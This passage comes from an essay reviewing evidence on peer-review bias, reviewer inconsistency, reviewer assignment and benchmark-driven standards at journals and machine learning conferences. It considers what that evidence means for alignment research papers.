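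The test of reviewers is better controlled because it compares people who reviewed the same paper but have different ties to the author, such as when only one of them went to the author's graduate school. Neither the paper's quality nor the author's decision to submit it can explain why they disagree. Each reviewer also judged other papers, so the test can account for some reviewers being harsher than others. Reviewers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to give a positive verdict to someone from their own doctoral programme and 3.7 points more likely to give one to a past or present colleague, but both estimates are imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Reviewers with two or more ties to the author were 6.7 points more favourable, and the evidence for that is stronger.

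This design rules out authors' choice as an explanation, but reviewers who know an author could still be better informed rather than biased. Carrell and colleagues used citations to distinguish better information from favouritism, and the results were mixed. Accepted papers by authors close to the editor in the co-authorship network received fewer citations, which suggests favouritism. Accepted papers whose authors had more ties to the reviewers received more, which suggests better information, but this effect was small and only marginally significant.

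This evidence comes from one journal, although 20 of its 37 editors had also edited elsewhere. *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* (Neveu, Neveu and colleagues, 2025) finds that personal ties matter even for editors with no research of their own to promote. It covers 33 *Nature* journals run by full-time professional editors. Authors who had once written with an editor, or worked at one of the editor's former institutions, had better chances of publishing in that editor's journal. Some of these differences changed after the journals adopted a policy on non-financial conflicts of interest in 2018.

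### Do editors favour their own topics?

Alignment researchers who complain about conferences object mainly to how topics and methods are treated. A preference for friends could affect that treatment, though only indirectly, since people who know one another often work in similar ways. *Who are the gatekeepers of economics?* (Baccini and Re, 2023) cites a review by Mazov and Gureev for the finding that an editorial board whose members have similar training and experience can restrict the themes and methods a journal publishes.

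The most direct test is *Leadership in Scholarship* (Önder, Popov and Schweitzer, 2024), which studied editors who took office between 1985 and 2011 at the *American Economic Review* (AER), one of the five most prestigious journals in economics. It used software to group words that tend to occur together into 200 topics and to estimate how much of each article from 1979 to 2014 belonged to each topic. For each editor and topic, it compared the journal's content in the three years before the appointment with the three years after. It also examined the editor's own papers, and used the other four leading journals to track trends across economics.

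What editors had written before their appointment did not predict how the AER changed; the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Topics that editors wrote about during their terms did become a little more common in the journal. This result is harder to interpret, because an editor who sees many good submissions on a subject may start writing about it too. The earlier content of the other four journals was a much stronger predictor than editors' writing before or during their terms.

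Önder and colleagues put the shift at 1.8 papers in every 100 for an editor interested in a single topic. That seems too high, because they measured all frequencies in logarithms. Their coefficient of 0.018 means that doubling a topic's share of the editor's own papers is associated with an increase of about 1.3% in its share of the journal. A topic that filled 1% of the AER would then fill about 1.013%. A conference poster on an earlier version of the study, which covered 1976 to 2013, called the shift "minor".

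But the study could easily have missed some influence. The AER has several editors at once, and Önder and colleagues did not know which editor had handled a paper or what the editors had rejected, so the other editors' decisions would dilute any one editor's preferences. The result also depends on how the topics are defined. When the researchers used 138 topics built around the standard subject codes of economics, editors' earlier work did predict the journal's later content, though the effect was again very small.

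They favor the interpretation that whoever appoints the editors chooses people who will keep the AER in step with its rivals. If so, the people who appoint editors have the influence. They allow that authors may instead have anticipated changes in journals' interests and submitted accordingly.

Topics also seem to change slowly in sociology. In *Editorial Transitions and Thematic Change in the American Journal of Sociology*, Sbalchiero and Tuzzi (2026) analysed 4,249 abstracts and found that topics varied from one editor to the next without abrupt breaks. They think editors subtly reshape the journal. But editors serve in different periods, and sociology was changing anyway, so it's hard to tell from one journal how far its editors were responsible.

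There is less evidence about methods. The American Political Science Review's *Notes from the Editors* (2022) describes one team's declared goal of widening the journal's range of topics and methods. A later team reported in the same journal that the mix of submissions by subfield had been "remarkably stable" across five editorial teams, and that the mix by method had also changed little. Declaring the goal seems to have had little effect on what political scientists submitted, though the editors could still have changed which submissions they accepted.

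### Favouring a topic or attracting better papers

In *Submissions Related to Editors' Research Are More Likely to Succeed*, Teo (2026) found that editors at four leading economics journals were less likely to desk-reject manuscripts related to their own research, even after controlling for research trends and each journal's mission. If the study had looked only at published papers, the result would have looked like straightforward favouritism.

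Teo used the reviewers' reports to measure the manuscripts' quality. If editors were sending out weak papers for review because they covered the editors' own subjects, reviewers should have rated those papers lower than the others they received. The ratings should have been no lower if authors were sending their better work to editors who would understand it. Teo's estimates support this second explanation, strategic submission. More productive economists were also especially likely to submit papers close to an editor's interests, and after review, the editor's interests made no difference to who was invited to revise.

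This is good evidence against favouritism, but it relies on reviewers being a fair check on the editor, and editors choose the reviewers. An editor who sends a paper on a favourite subject to reviewers who also like that subject will get favourable reports, and the paper will look better than it is.

The makeup of an editorial board may affect which topics get published more than one editor's preferences do. Funk and colleagues studied 15 leading economics journals and found 2,322 papers that named the editor in charge. Female editors accepted papers on labour, health and education more often than male editors did, and papers on mathematical and quantitative methods much less often. The two groups shared only about half of their 20 most common subfields. Fertility was only on the women's list, and mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for people who have private information, was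 only on the men's.

The difference may not reflect editors' tastes, because journals often send papers to the editor who knows the subject. Funk and colleagues therefore also counted how many of 156 topics each journal covered per year between 1960 and 2019. Among the eight general-interest journals, those that appointed more women as editors covered more topics, but specialist journals showed no such pattern. The journals did not pick editors at random, so it isn't clear that the appointments caused the broader coverage. A journal that had already decided to cover more topics might well appoint more women as part of the same effort.

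Women editors also published more papers by women, but the difference disappeared once Funk and colleagues controlled for subject. With the same control, the papers women editors published were cited as often as those men editors published. New editors may therefore help an underrepresented group simply by handling the subjects its members work on, without favouring the authors themselves and with no apparent loss of quality. An area chair who knew agent foundations might do the same for alignment theorists, if those theorists were already submitting papers good enough to accept.

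### From journals to conferences

Personal ties should matter less at ICML, which hides authors' names from reviewers, than at the *Journal of Human Resources*, where reviewers could see them. But in a field as small as agent foundations, a reviewer can probably often guess who wrote a paper.

Hiding names doesn't hide a paper's topic or method, so the research on topics is more relevant to alignment. It suggests that a single gatekeeper's interests seldom change what a journal publishes very much. They should affect a large conference even less, because each person there handles so few of the papers. *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017), a study of *PLOS ONE*, which like a large conference divides its decisions among many working researchers, recommends limiting how many papers an editor can handle. Large conferences already spread the work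 widely, so individual preferences mostly add noise to their decisions.

Studies of editors are badly suited to finding preferences that most reviewers share, because they compare editors with one another and so detect only their differences. If every editor of the AER for 30 years had wanted the same kind of evidence, Önder and colleagues would have found no effect of individual editors. Their finding that the journal moves with its rivals is consistent with editors having no strong tastes or all having the same one. The complaint that machine learning conferences undervalue work without benchmark scores is about a shared taste. Yearly turnover of reviewers wouldn't necessarily correct it, since many of the new reviewers are past authors.

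Program chairs resemble journal editors more closely because they control criteria and recruitment. But their teams change too often to compare several years before and after an appointment, and submissions have grown so fast that any change in the program under new chairs could easily have come from a change in what authors submitted.

Teo's explanation doesn't fully apply to machine learning either. An economist can look up who edits a journal and send a paper to someone who works on the same subject. Authors who submit to ICML don't choose their area chair, so they are much less able to do this, though they can still choose between conferences or decide not to write the paper.

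The method that Carrell and colleagues used for reviewers would transfer best to machine learning conferences, where each paper also has several reviewers. One could test whether a reviewer who uses a paper's method scores it higher than the others do. This would be a more direct test of bias toward one's own interests than anything in the research on editors, and it would complement experiments on reviewers' expertise. Even ICLR, which publishes its reviews, keeps reviewers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which methods each one uses. The organisers would have to run the test themselves or share the records with someone who could.

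## How much does the verdict depend on who reviews a paper?

NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Chance therefore decides many outcomes, but chance alone doesn't favour any method. To find out whether certain reviewers favour certain kinds of work, researchers have to measure how close each reviewer is to each submission. The main studies that measure this come from medicine and neuroscience, and they disagree about whether closeness makes a reviewer kinder or harsher.

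### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review about a tenth of that year's submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), their later account, covers 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 25.9%, and both accepted 22. Counting those 22 twice, the committees made 87 acceptances, 43 of which were for papers the other committee rejected. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had a roughly even chance of rejection by the other.

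A disagreement rate of 26% understates how much the committees differed over which papers to accept, because both rejected most papers, and a paper that both reject counts as agreement. Even so, they agreed much more often than they would have by chance. If each had picked the same number of papers at random, it would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices.

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment on 882 papers, again about a tenth of submissions. The two committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023). *The Review Lottery*, by the independent researcher Feilian Huang (2026), reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but that only 99 papers were accepted by both. Across the two committees, 50.6% of acceptances went to papers that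 the other committee rejected.

The rate barely changed while the conference grew more than fivefold. The comparison is rough because the 2014 sample was small, and the true rate that year could have been anywhere from about 19% to 33%. The 2021 figure also includes papers that authors withdrew before a decision. Without those, the rate was 26.6%, even closer to the 2014 result.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily. Committees agree fairly well on which papers are poor, but a stricter cut-off would mostly leave them choosing among good papers, where they agree least.

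Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected individual opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, they compared the scores with citations and found no correlation among accepted papers, although rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more after appearing elsewhere. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The result for accepted papers is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it seems, because those papers all had fairly high scores and a correlation is hard to detect within a narrow range.

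No conference can duplicate its reviewing every year, so Huang tried to estimate the same quantity from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The model treats each score as the paper's underlying quality plus the reviewer's own deviation, rounded to a step on that year's rating scale. If quality varies among papers with variance σ², and reviewers' deviations have a variance of 1, the share of the variation that comes from the paper is

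ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1)

This share was between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the year, in line with the half that Cortes and Lawrence found. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and turned their scores into decisions with a rule fitted to ICLR's real decisions. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. There was no reliable trend over the nine years, although submissions rose about 24-fold.

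The method probably makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, while the real committees' rate was 26.6%. One reason is that ICLR publishes only final scores, after reviewers have read one another's comments. When discussion brings the scores closer together, the model treats the agreement as an effect of the paper itself.

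Under Huang's decision rule, a paper that splits its reviewers does only slightly worse than one with the same average score and no split. Adding a full point to the standard deviation of a paper's scores has about the same effect as lowering its average by 0.04 points. This matters for unusual work, because a method that some reviewers love and others dislike is held back almost entirely by the low scores rather than by the disagreement itself.

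Area chairs are supposed to correct for poor reviews, but they may not recognise them. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked reviewers, chairs and authors at NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of reviews. These ratings were about as inconsistent and subjective as ratings of papers. The researchers also padded some reviews with repeated instructions and copied abstracts. The padded versions scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

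*The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) describes the reliability of peer review in general, not only in machine learning, as low because reviewers of the same work so often disagree.

Disagreement among reviewers may even help unpopular kinds of research. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing subjectivity from reviewing, because variation in reviewers' judgments can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

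The experiments also can't cleanly separate noise from tilt. Both committees came from the same pool of reviewers, so a preference that nearly everyone shared would have shown up as agreement, and one that only some held would have shown up as noise. Suppose one reviewer in five likes theoretical work and the others don't. Two committees will often disagree about a theoretical paper because the decision depends on which reviewers it gets, but theoretical papers will still do worse on average.

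### Are close reviewers harsher or kinder?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which the researchers redesigned a grant competition at an American medical school so that they could assign reviewers at random. The school invited ideas for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages, each by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as reviewers. Some had published on the disease area, some had only co-written papers with people who had, and some had no link to it. Each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without seeing the authors' names or talking to other reviewers.

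To measure how far each reviewer was from each proposal, a librarian gave every proposal keywords from the standard vocabulary of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on the reviewer's own publications and ranked the 2,130 pairs from closest to most distant. They then estimated

Score = β × distance + reviewer effect + proposal effect + error

The reviewer effect accounts for reviewers who are harsh with everyone, and the proposal effect accounts for proposals that everyone likes. The remaining difference is how much higher or lower a reviewer scored a proposal than those two effects would predict. Distance runs from 0 to 1, so β is the difference in score between the closest and most distant reviewer-proposal pairs, after accounting for both effects.

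Specialists were harsher. The estimate of β was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.33, so the most distant reviewers scored proposals almost a point higher than the closest ones. Scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the reviewer and proposal effects were removed. Distance therefore had a large effect for a single factor but left most of the disagreement unexplained.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more in a proposal, mostly flaws. They also considered whether reviewers were protecting their own territory. If so, the closest reviewers' scores should have stood out, or reviewers should have been especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work. Neither happened. Scores fell steadily the closer a proposal was to the reviewer's own work, and the pattern was similar for junior and senior reviewers.

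Scores also varied with a proposal's novelty, which the researchers measured as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty was associated with higher scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Despite extensive controls, the novel proposals may really have been weaker, since novelty can't be assigned at random. Specialists were no more forgiving of novelty than other reviewers. If the same is true in machine learning, sending an unfamiliar kind of alignment paper to experts on its topic may not protect it from lower scores.

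Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, points the other way. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. She counted an applicant as close to a panel member if the member had cited the applicant's work. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members, who serve longer than temporary ones and presumably have more influence. An appendix to the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, shows that among applicants cited by two reviewers, quality was statistically similar whether those reviewers were permanent or temporary.

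Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of a grant by 2.2%. But the panels' decisions on these applicants also corresponded more closely to research quality, as measured by citations. Li concludes that expertise improved decisions at least as much as bias harmed them, and that seeking impartial evaluators could therefore lower the quality of the research that gets funded.

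Neuroscience reviewers also gave higher scores to papers by people close to them. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined the files of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. It measured closeness in co-authorship steps, with a past co-author one step away, a co-author's co-author two, and everyone else three or more. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to one of the authors.

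*PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not its importance or novelty. Its reviewers still agreed very little, with a reliability of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences of taste about what is important therefore can't fully explain their disagreement.

Reviewers two steps away in the network were kinder than those three or more steps away, though neither group had much to gain from doing the author a favour, so friendship doesn't explain everything either. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people close in the network share a "school of thought", including assumptions about how to do research properly. Neuroscience has several such divisions, including one between experimentalists and computational modellers. They cite a study of British physics grants in which Travis and Collins described a committee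 member who asked for more reports on a proposal because all its referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Authors could suggest reviewers at the time, and they had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) found that author-suggested reviewers at the same journal gave much higher ratings. Close reviewers could therefore have given higher ratings partly because authors picked people who already liked their work. Teplitskiy and colleagues also had no independent measure of manuscript quality, so close reviewers may have been too generous or distant ones too strict.

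| Study | What made a reviewer close | What the reviewer judged | Names visible? | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Publications on similar topics | Short grant proposals | No | Lower scores |
| Li | Having cited the applicant | Grant applications | Yes | Better odds of a grant, and decisions that followed quality more closely |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Few co-authorship steps | Finished papers, for validity only | Yes | Higher scores |

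These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because each study measured a different kind of closeness. Knowing a topic well may make a reviewer quicker to find faults, while sharing the author's assumptions or liking the author makes the same reviewer more willing to forgive them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the NIH result might differ from theirs because names are visible and discussion is open at the NIH.

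Machine learning conferences hide authors' names, as the medical school did, but a reviewer can usually tell from the text which school of thought a paper comes from. A reviewer who builds safety benchmarks works on a topic close to agent foundations and knows enough to find fault with a paper on it, but doesn't share the paper's assumptions about what counts as a result. If both findings carry over, such a reviewer would be harder on the paper than an alignment theorist or a complete outsider would, though nobody has tested this on alignment papers.

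### What reviewers can and cannot tell apart

The economist Kevin Boudreau, who led the medical school experiment, has since reviewed 52 randomised or similar experiments on peer review. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), he finds that procedural changes, such as paying or training reviewers, often affect how reviewers behave but seldom affect their verdicts, which vary mainly with who the reviewers are and what they know.

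That second point has narrower support than the number 52 suggests. Boudreau's main evidence on expertise is his own 2016 experiment. Most of the other trials of reviewer expertise added a specialist to the usual reviewers, so they can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having another reviewer. In one, a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the reviewers of some manuscripts. After revision, those manuscripts had improved by 5.5 points more on a checklist of reporting quality than manuscripts without a statistician, a gain the journal's researchers called small. Boudreau also excluded conference proceedings, which left out most computer science experiments.

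A trial at three journals of the BMJ group is more relevant to conferences because adding a specialist reviewer affected what got rejected. The journals randomly assigned 400 manuscripts reviewing medical evidence to ordinary peer review, either alone or with an added librarian who specialised in literature searches. There was no statistically detectable difference between the groups in how well the first revised versions reported their searches. But editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject a manuscript at the first decision if a librarian had been assigned to it. The researchers concluded that the librarians had made no measurable difference to quality. Boudreau disagrees because a librarian who exposes a bad search may get the paper rejected before anyone can measure an improvement.

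Boudreau also claims that reviewers are better at filtering out weak work than at ranking good work, as Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS. In one experiment, reviewers for an emergency medicine journal received a manuscript with planted errors. They named only a minority of the errors, but just 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance. When panels at American funding agencies reassessed proposals, they disagreed mostly about those near the cut-off and reliably identified those well below it.

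In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated and badly flawed paper to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Boudreau treats this as a failure of fringe journals with little reputation to protect, which seems fair, since the major conferences have much more to lose.

Boudreau suggests that reviewers can agree on which papers are weak because they share foundations and widely accepted standards of rigour and plausibility. Relying on those standards creates a difficulty for alignment research. Most machine learning reviewers know the standards by which a poor interpretability paper fails, but a paper on agent foundations may look weak by the same standards because it has no experiments, whether or not its mathematics is good. Peer review is best at filtering out weak work, but the evidence for this comes from fields where reviewers broadly agree on what a competent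 paper looks like.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the mix of reviewers could matter. Suppose a paper on an unusual method needs two favourable reviews out of three, and reviewers decide independently. A specialist sympathetic to the method favours the paper with probability 0.6, and any other reviewer with probability 0.3.

If 10% of the pool are specialists and the conference picks reviewers at random, the chance that any one review is favourable is

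p = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33

and the chance of at least two favourable reviews is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.25

If half the pool are specialists, p rises to 0.45 and the chance of acceptance to about 43%. If the conference assigns two specialists and one other reviewer, the paper gets in when both specialists favour it (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or when one of them does and the other reviewer agrees (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.144). That comes to about 50%, double the same paper's original chance.

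Much of the gap comes from papers that no specialist reviews. If 10% of reviewers are specialists and reviewers are assigned at random, 73% of papers on the method have no specialist among their three reviewers. If 50% are specialists, that share falls to about 13%.

A higher acceptance rate isn't better in itself, though, because sympathetic specialists may also be too kind to weak work. Suppose they favour a weak paper with probability 0.4, while other reviewers do so with probability 0.1. If Boudreau and colleagues' result applies, however, specialists could be the stricter group. The table covers both cases and swaps the first case's probabilities for strict specialists.

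| How the conference picks three reviewers | Good paper, sympathetic specialists | Weak paper, sympathetic specialists | Good paper, strict specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 10% specialists in the pool | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| At random, 50% specialists in the pool | 43% | 16% | 43% |
| Two specialists and one other | 50% | 21% | 34% |

Assigning two sympathetic specialists doubles the acceptance rate of good papers but more than quadruples that of weak ones. If authors submit equal numbers of each, the share of accepted papers that are weak rises from about 15% to 29%. A conference might still prefer this policy if missing a good idea is worse than publishing a bad one. If the specialists are strict, the same policy cuts a good paper's chances from 60% to 34%, so an alignment researcher with a good paper would be worse off for having asked for expert reviewers.

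Real conferences usually assign four reviewers, who read one another's reports before the area chair recommends a decision, and even specialists in the same method disagree. The example shows only that a moderate difference between groups of reviewers can change acceptance rates substantially.

### How papers find their reviewers

Since it matters so much who reviews a paper, it also matters how conferences match reviewers with papers. Besides reviewers' bids, large machine learning conferences generally use text similarity and subject areas. Software compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and gives the pair a similarity score. Authors and reviewers also choose subject areas from a list, and the software can favour pairs whose choices overlap. The organisers combine the bids, similarity scores and subject areas into one score, s, for every pair of reviewer and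 paper.

A common approach is then to pick the set of assignments with the highest total score. Each paper must get its full number of reviewers, no reviewer may exceed a set limit, and the software leaves out anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author. This serves the average paper well but can leave a few papers with very poor matches. Take two papers and two reviewers, with one paper each and these invented scores:

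| | Mainstream paper | Niche paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer Y | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Giving reviewer X the mainstream paper and reviewer Y the niche one yields a total match score of 1.1. Swapping the papers yields 1.0, so the software chooses the first option. The niche paper then goes to Y, who knows almost nothing about it, even though X was a better match. A rule that maximized the lowest score would have given X the niche paper, and both scores would have been 0.5.

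The observatory that runs the ALMA radio telescope in Chile adopted a rule of this second kind in 2023. ALMA's applicants review one another's proposals, and the observatory had previously matched them by keywords. The new system, which Corvillon, Carpenter and Shah describe in *Optimizing Proposal Assignments in the Distributed Peer Review System*, compares each proposal's topics with those of the reviewer's past proposals and gives priority to the proposals that are hardest to match. The share of assignments in which reviewers called themselves experts rose from 45% to 65%, and the share in which they called themselves non-experts fell from 10% to 5%. ALMA changed its similarity measure and assignment rule at the same time, so it isn't clear which helped more. Corvillon and colleagues did not report whether better matching changed which proposals won telescope time.

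Even a perfect rule can only assign the specialists a conference has. Suppose that authors submit 40 papers on agent foundations and the organisers want two specialists for each. That makes 80 reviews, the full workload of 16 specialists at five papers each. Unlike interpretability specialists, these 16 could be hard to find even among ICML's nearly 18,000 reviewers, because reviewers normally need two earlier papers in related venues and the main conferences accept only a handful on agent foundations each year. In a field that small, many of those who qualify will have written with the authors or work alongside them, so the conflict rules exclude them.

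Text matching can make the shortage worse. A specialist whose best work is in preprints or forum posts may look like a poor match if the software uses only their conference papers. The software can also pick reviewers who share a paper's vocabulary but lack the relevant expertise, much as Roytburg and Miller's keyword search picked up unrelated papers. A paper about what makes something an agent could go to people who train agents to play games.

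Bids help only if the right reviewers see the paper. Nobody reads 24,000 abstracts, so reviewers tend to bid on what the software shows them first or what they find by searching for familiar terms. If few reviewers bid on a paper, the software can use only its text and subject area. The subject area doesn't help if the list has a single entry for all of safety, because a reviewer who studies jailbreaks and a theorist who studies goal-directedness would tick the same box.

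An area chair who notices a bad match can invite another reviewer, but a specialist may be hard to find. In the BMJ trial, editors invited librarians from an international register of people who had volunteered to review, and some manuscripts still needed eight to eleven invitations before anyone agreed.

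## Do the field's standards for a good paper favour some alignment methods?

Even reviewers with no preferred method can give some methods an advantage if they judge every paper by criteria that those methods meet more easily. In machine learning, critics complain most about judging papers by benchmark scores, which suits interpretability experiments better than theorems about agents or studies of people. This practice is well documented, but its effect on alignment papers is mostly inferred.

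Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of method-A papers and 60% of method-B papers are sound, and that reviewers accept all the sound papers that improve on an earlier score and reject the rest. If 80% of the sound A papers and 30% of the sound B papers can show an improvement, the conference accepts 48% of all A papers and 18% of all B papers. A second committee applying the same standard would make the same decisions, and hiding authors' names or replacing a hostile reviewer would not change them.

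The conference is right to reject the B papers if they fail to improve the score because they are worse, but it is rejecting good work if they fail because a score can't measure what they contribute.

### How benchmark scores became proof of merit

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication counts to trace the rise of benchmarks to DARPA, the American military research agency.

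Until the late 1980s, AI researchers had many competing theories and no agreed way to choose among them. DARPA's programme managers often couldn't assess the work they were paying for. According to a history commissioned by the agency, they watched speakers for signs of nervousness and other grantees for their reactions. Then the field failed to deliver what it had promised and lost its funding. In 1985 a programme manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed. The most accurate team would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

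In the first contest, in 1987, a speech recognition system built on hand-written rules competed against a statistical one. Linguists had derided the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, and it won easily the following year, when five more teams took part. The score was crude because it ignored grammar and meaning, but it settled a debate that had gone on for years.

Other parts of AI copied the idea. Koch and Peterson write that record scores eventually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main conferences. They give no acceptance data, and the claim can't be literally true, because those conferences kept publishing pure theory. But they show how a change in what reviewers expect can change what researchers build. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave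 researchers a reason to design methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger deep learning models and accepts one kind of evidence. If a paper needs a record score to count as significant, the safest career choice is to improve the current best system slightly. Publications on deep learning rose sharply after 2013, while work on other methods stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson also attribute the rise of deep learning partly to graphics cards, huge datasets and money from companies such as Google and Facebook, so reviewing standards are only one of several causes.

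The standards once favoured mathematical rigour more. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS in 2017, they recalled the "rigor police" who had kept them honest about their mathematics ten years earlier, and they compared current deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, objected that sticking to methods because they have a theory was like searching for lost keys under a street light.

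LeCun's side can cite the history of deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also treats the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarking, even though researchers broke a basic rule of statistics by publishing their test data for everyone to reuse.

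But benchmarks had also helped to push neural networks out of favour. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and researchers moved to it. The two accounts are compatible, because a benchmark lets an unpopular method win once it works but gives its supporters nothing to show before then. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them while they were out of fashion. A new interpretability technique could one day win over sceptics as AlexNet did, but most work on agent foundations can't do this because it doesn't aim to raise a score.

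### What influential papers present as their merits

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure what the field prizes. They took 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read more than 3,500 sentences, noting by hand each quality presented as a merit. Two people coded 40% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. That is reasonable agreement for such a loosely defined task, but the results still depend a good deal on the coders' judgement.

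Performance was the most common value. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, ranks building on past work second, generalization third, efficiency fourth and novelty sixth among 67 prominent values. Birhane and colleagues also found that the highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

The study shows how successful authors present their work, which isn't quite the same as what reviewers reward, since it has no rejected papers for comparison. Choosing papers by citations also favours tools that other researchers can use, and researchers who build a tool naturally advertise its speed and accuracy. The sample ends in 2019, before most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted.

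Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of coding in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They reduced the list to ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and built word lists to detect each value. On held-out sentences, the word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. They then ran the word lists over 226,600 abstracts from 86 publication venues between 2013 and 2022.

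Abstracts in AI areas such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Abstracts in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing were more likely than those in traditional computer science to mention openness, and less likely to mention novelty, efficiency or simplicity. In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as authors learning to spell out the merits of their work.

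The word lists partly measure style, since a stock phrase such as "propose a technique" counts as a sign of novelty. But style may matter to an overworked reviewer. An alignment researcher trained in human-computer interaction who follows that field's conventions for abstracts will tend to leave out the merits that machine learning authors put first.

### Three alignment papers under the same criteria

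NeurIPS reviewers judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The *Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026) do not require a benchmark. Claims can rest on theory or experiments, and new insight into existing methods counts as original. But under the guidelines, reviewers also consider whether a paper addresses a difficult task better than earlier work did, and whether others are likely to use its ideas or build on them. Some kinds of paper would do better than others on these questions.

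In an interpretability experiment, researchers might find a pattern inside a language model that appears when the model gives false answers, suppress it, and measure how much the error rate falls. Their paper would have a numerical result, a comparison with earlier methods and code that others can run. Many people could build on it, since interpretability is the largest subject among the safety papers that the main conferences accept.

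The weak point of interpretability research is showing what its findings mean. A pattern that predicts a model's false answers may not cause them, and there is no known correct explanation of a model to check against. Zachary Lipton, another researcher in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, doubts that reviewers scrutinise this enough. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, so Lipton suspects that sceptics of interpretability stay away and leave "a cycle of affirmation". Lipton adds that when researchers tested explanation methods on real users, the results were overwhelmingly negative. This was one person's impression in 2023, and much of it concerned methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision. If it still holds, interpretability benefits both from criteria it meets easily and from reviewers who already believe in it.

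Small scale can also count against the same paper. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so they may respond to a sharp experiment on a small network by asking for larger models. That hurts researchers without much computing power, whatever their topic.

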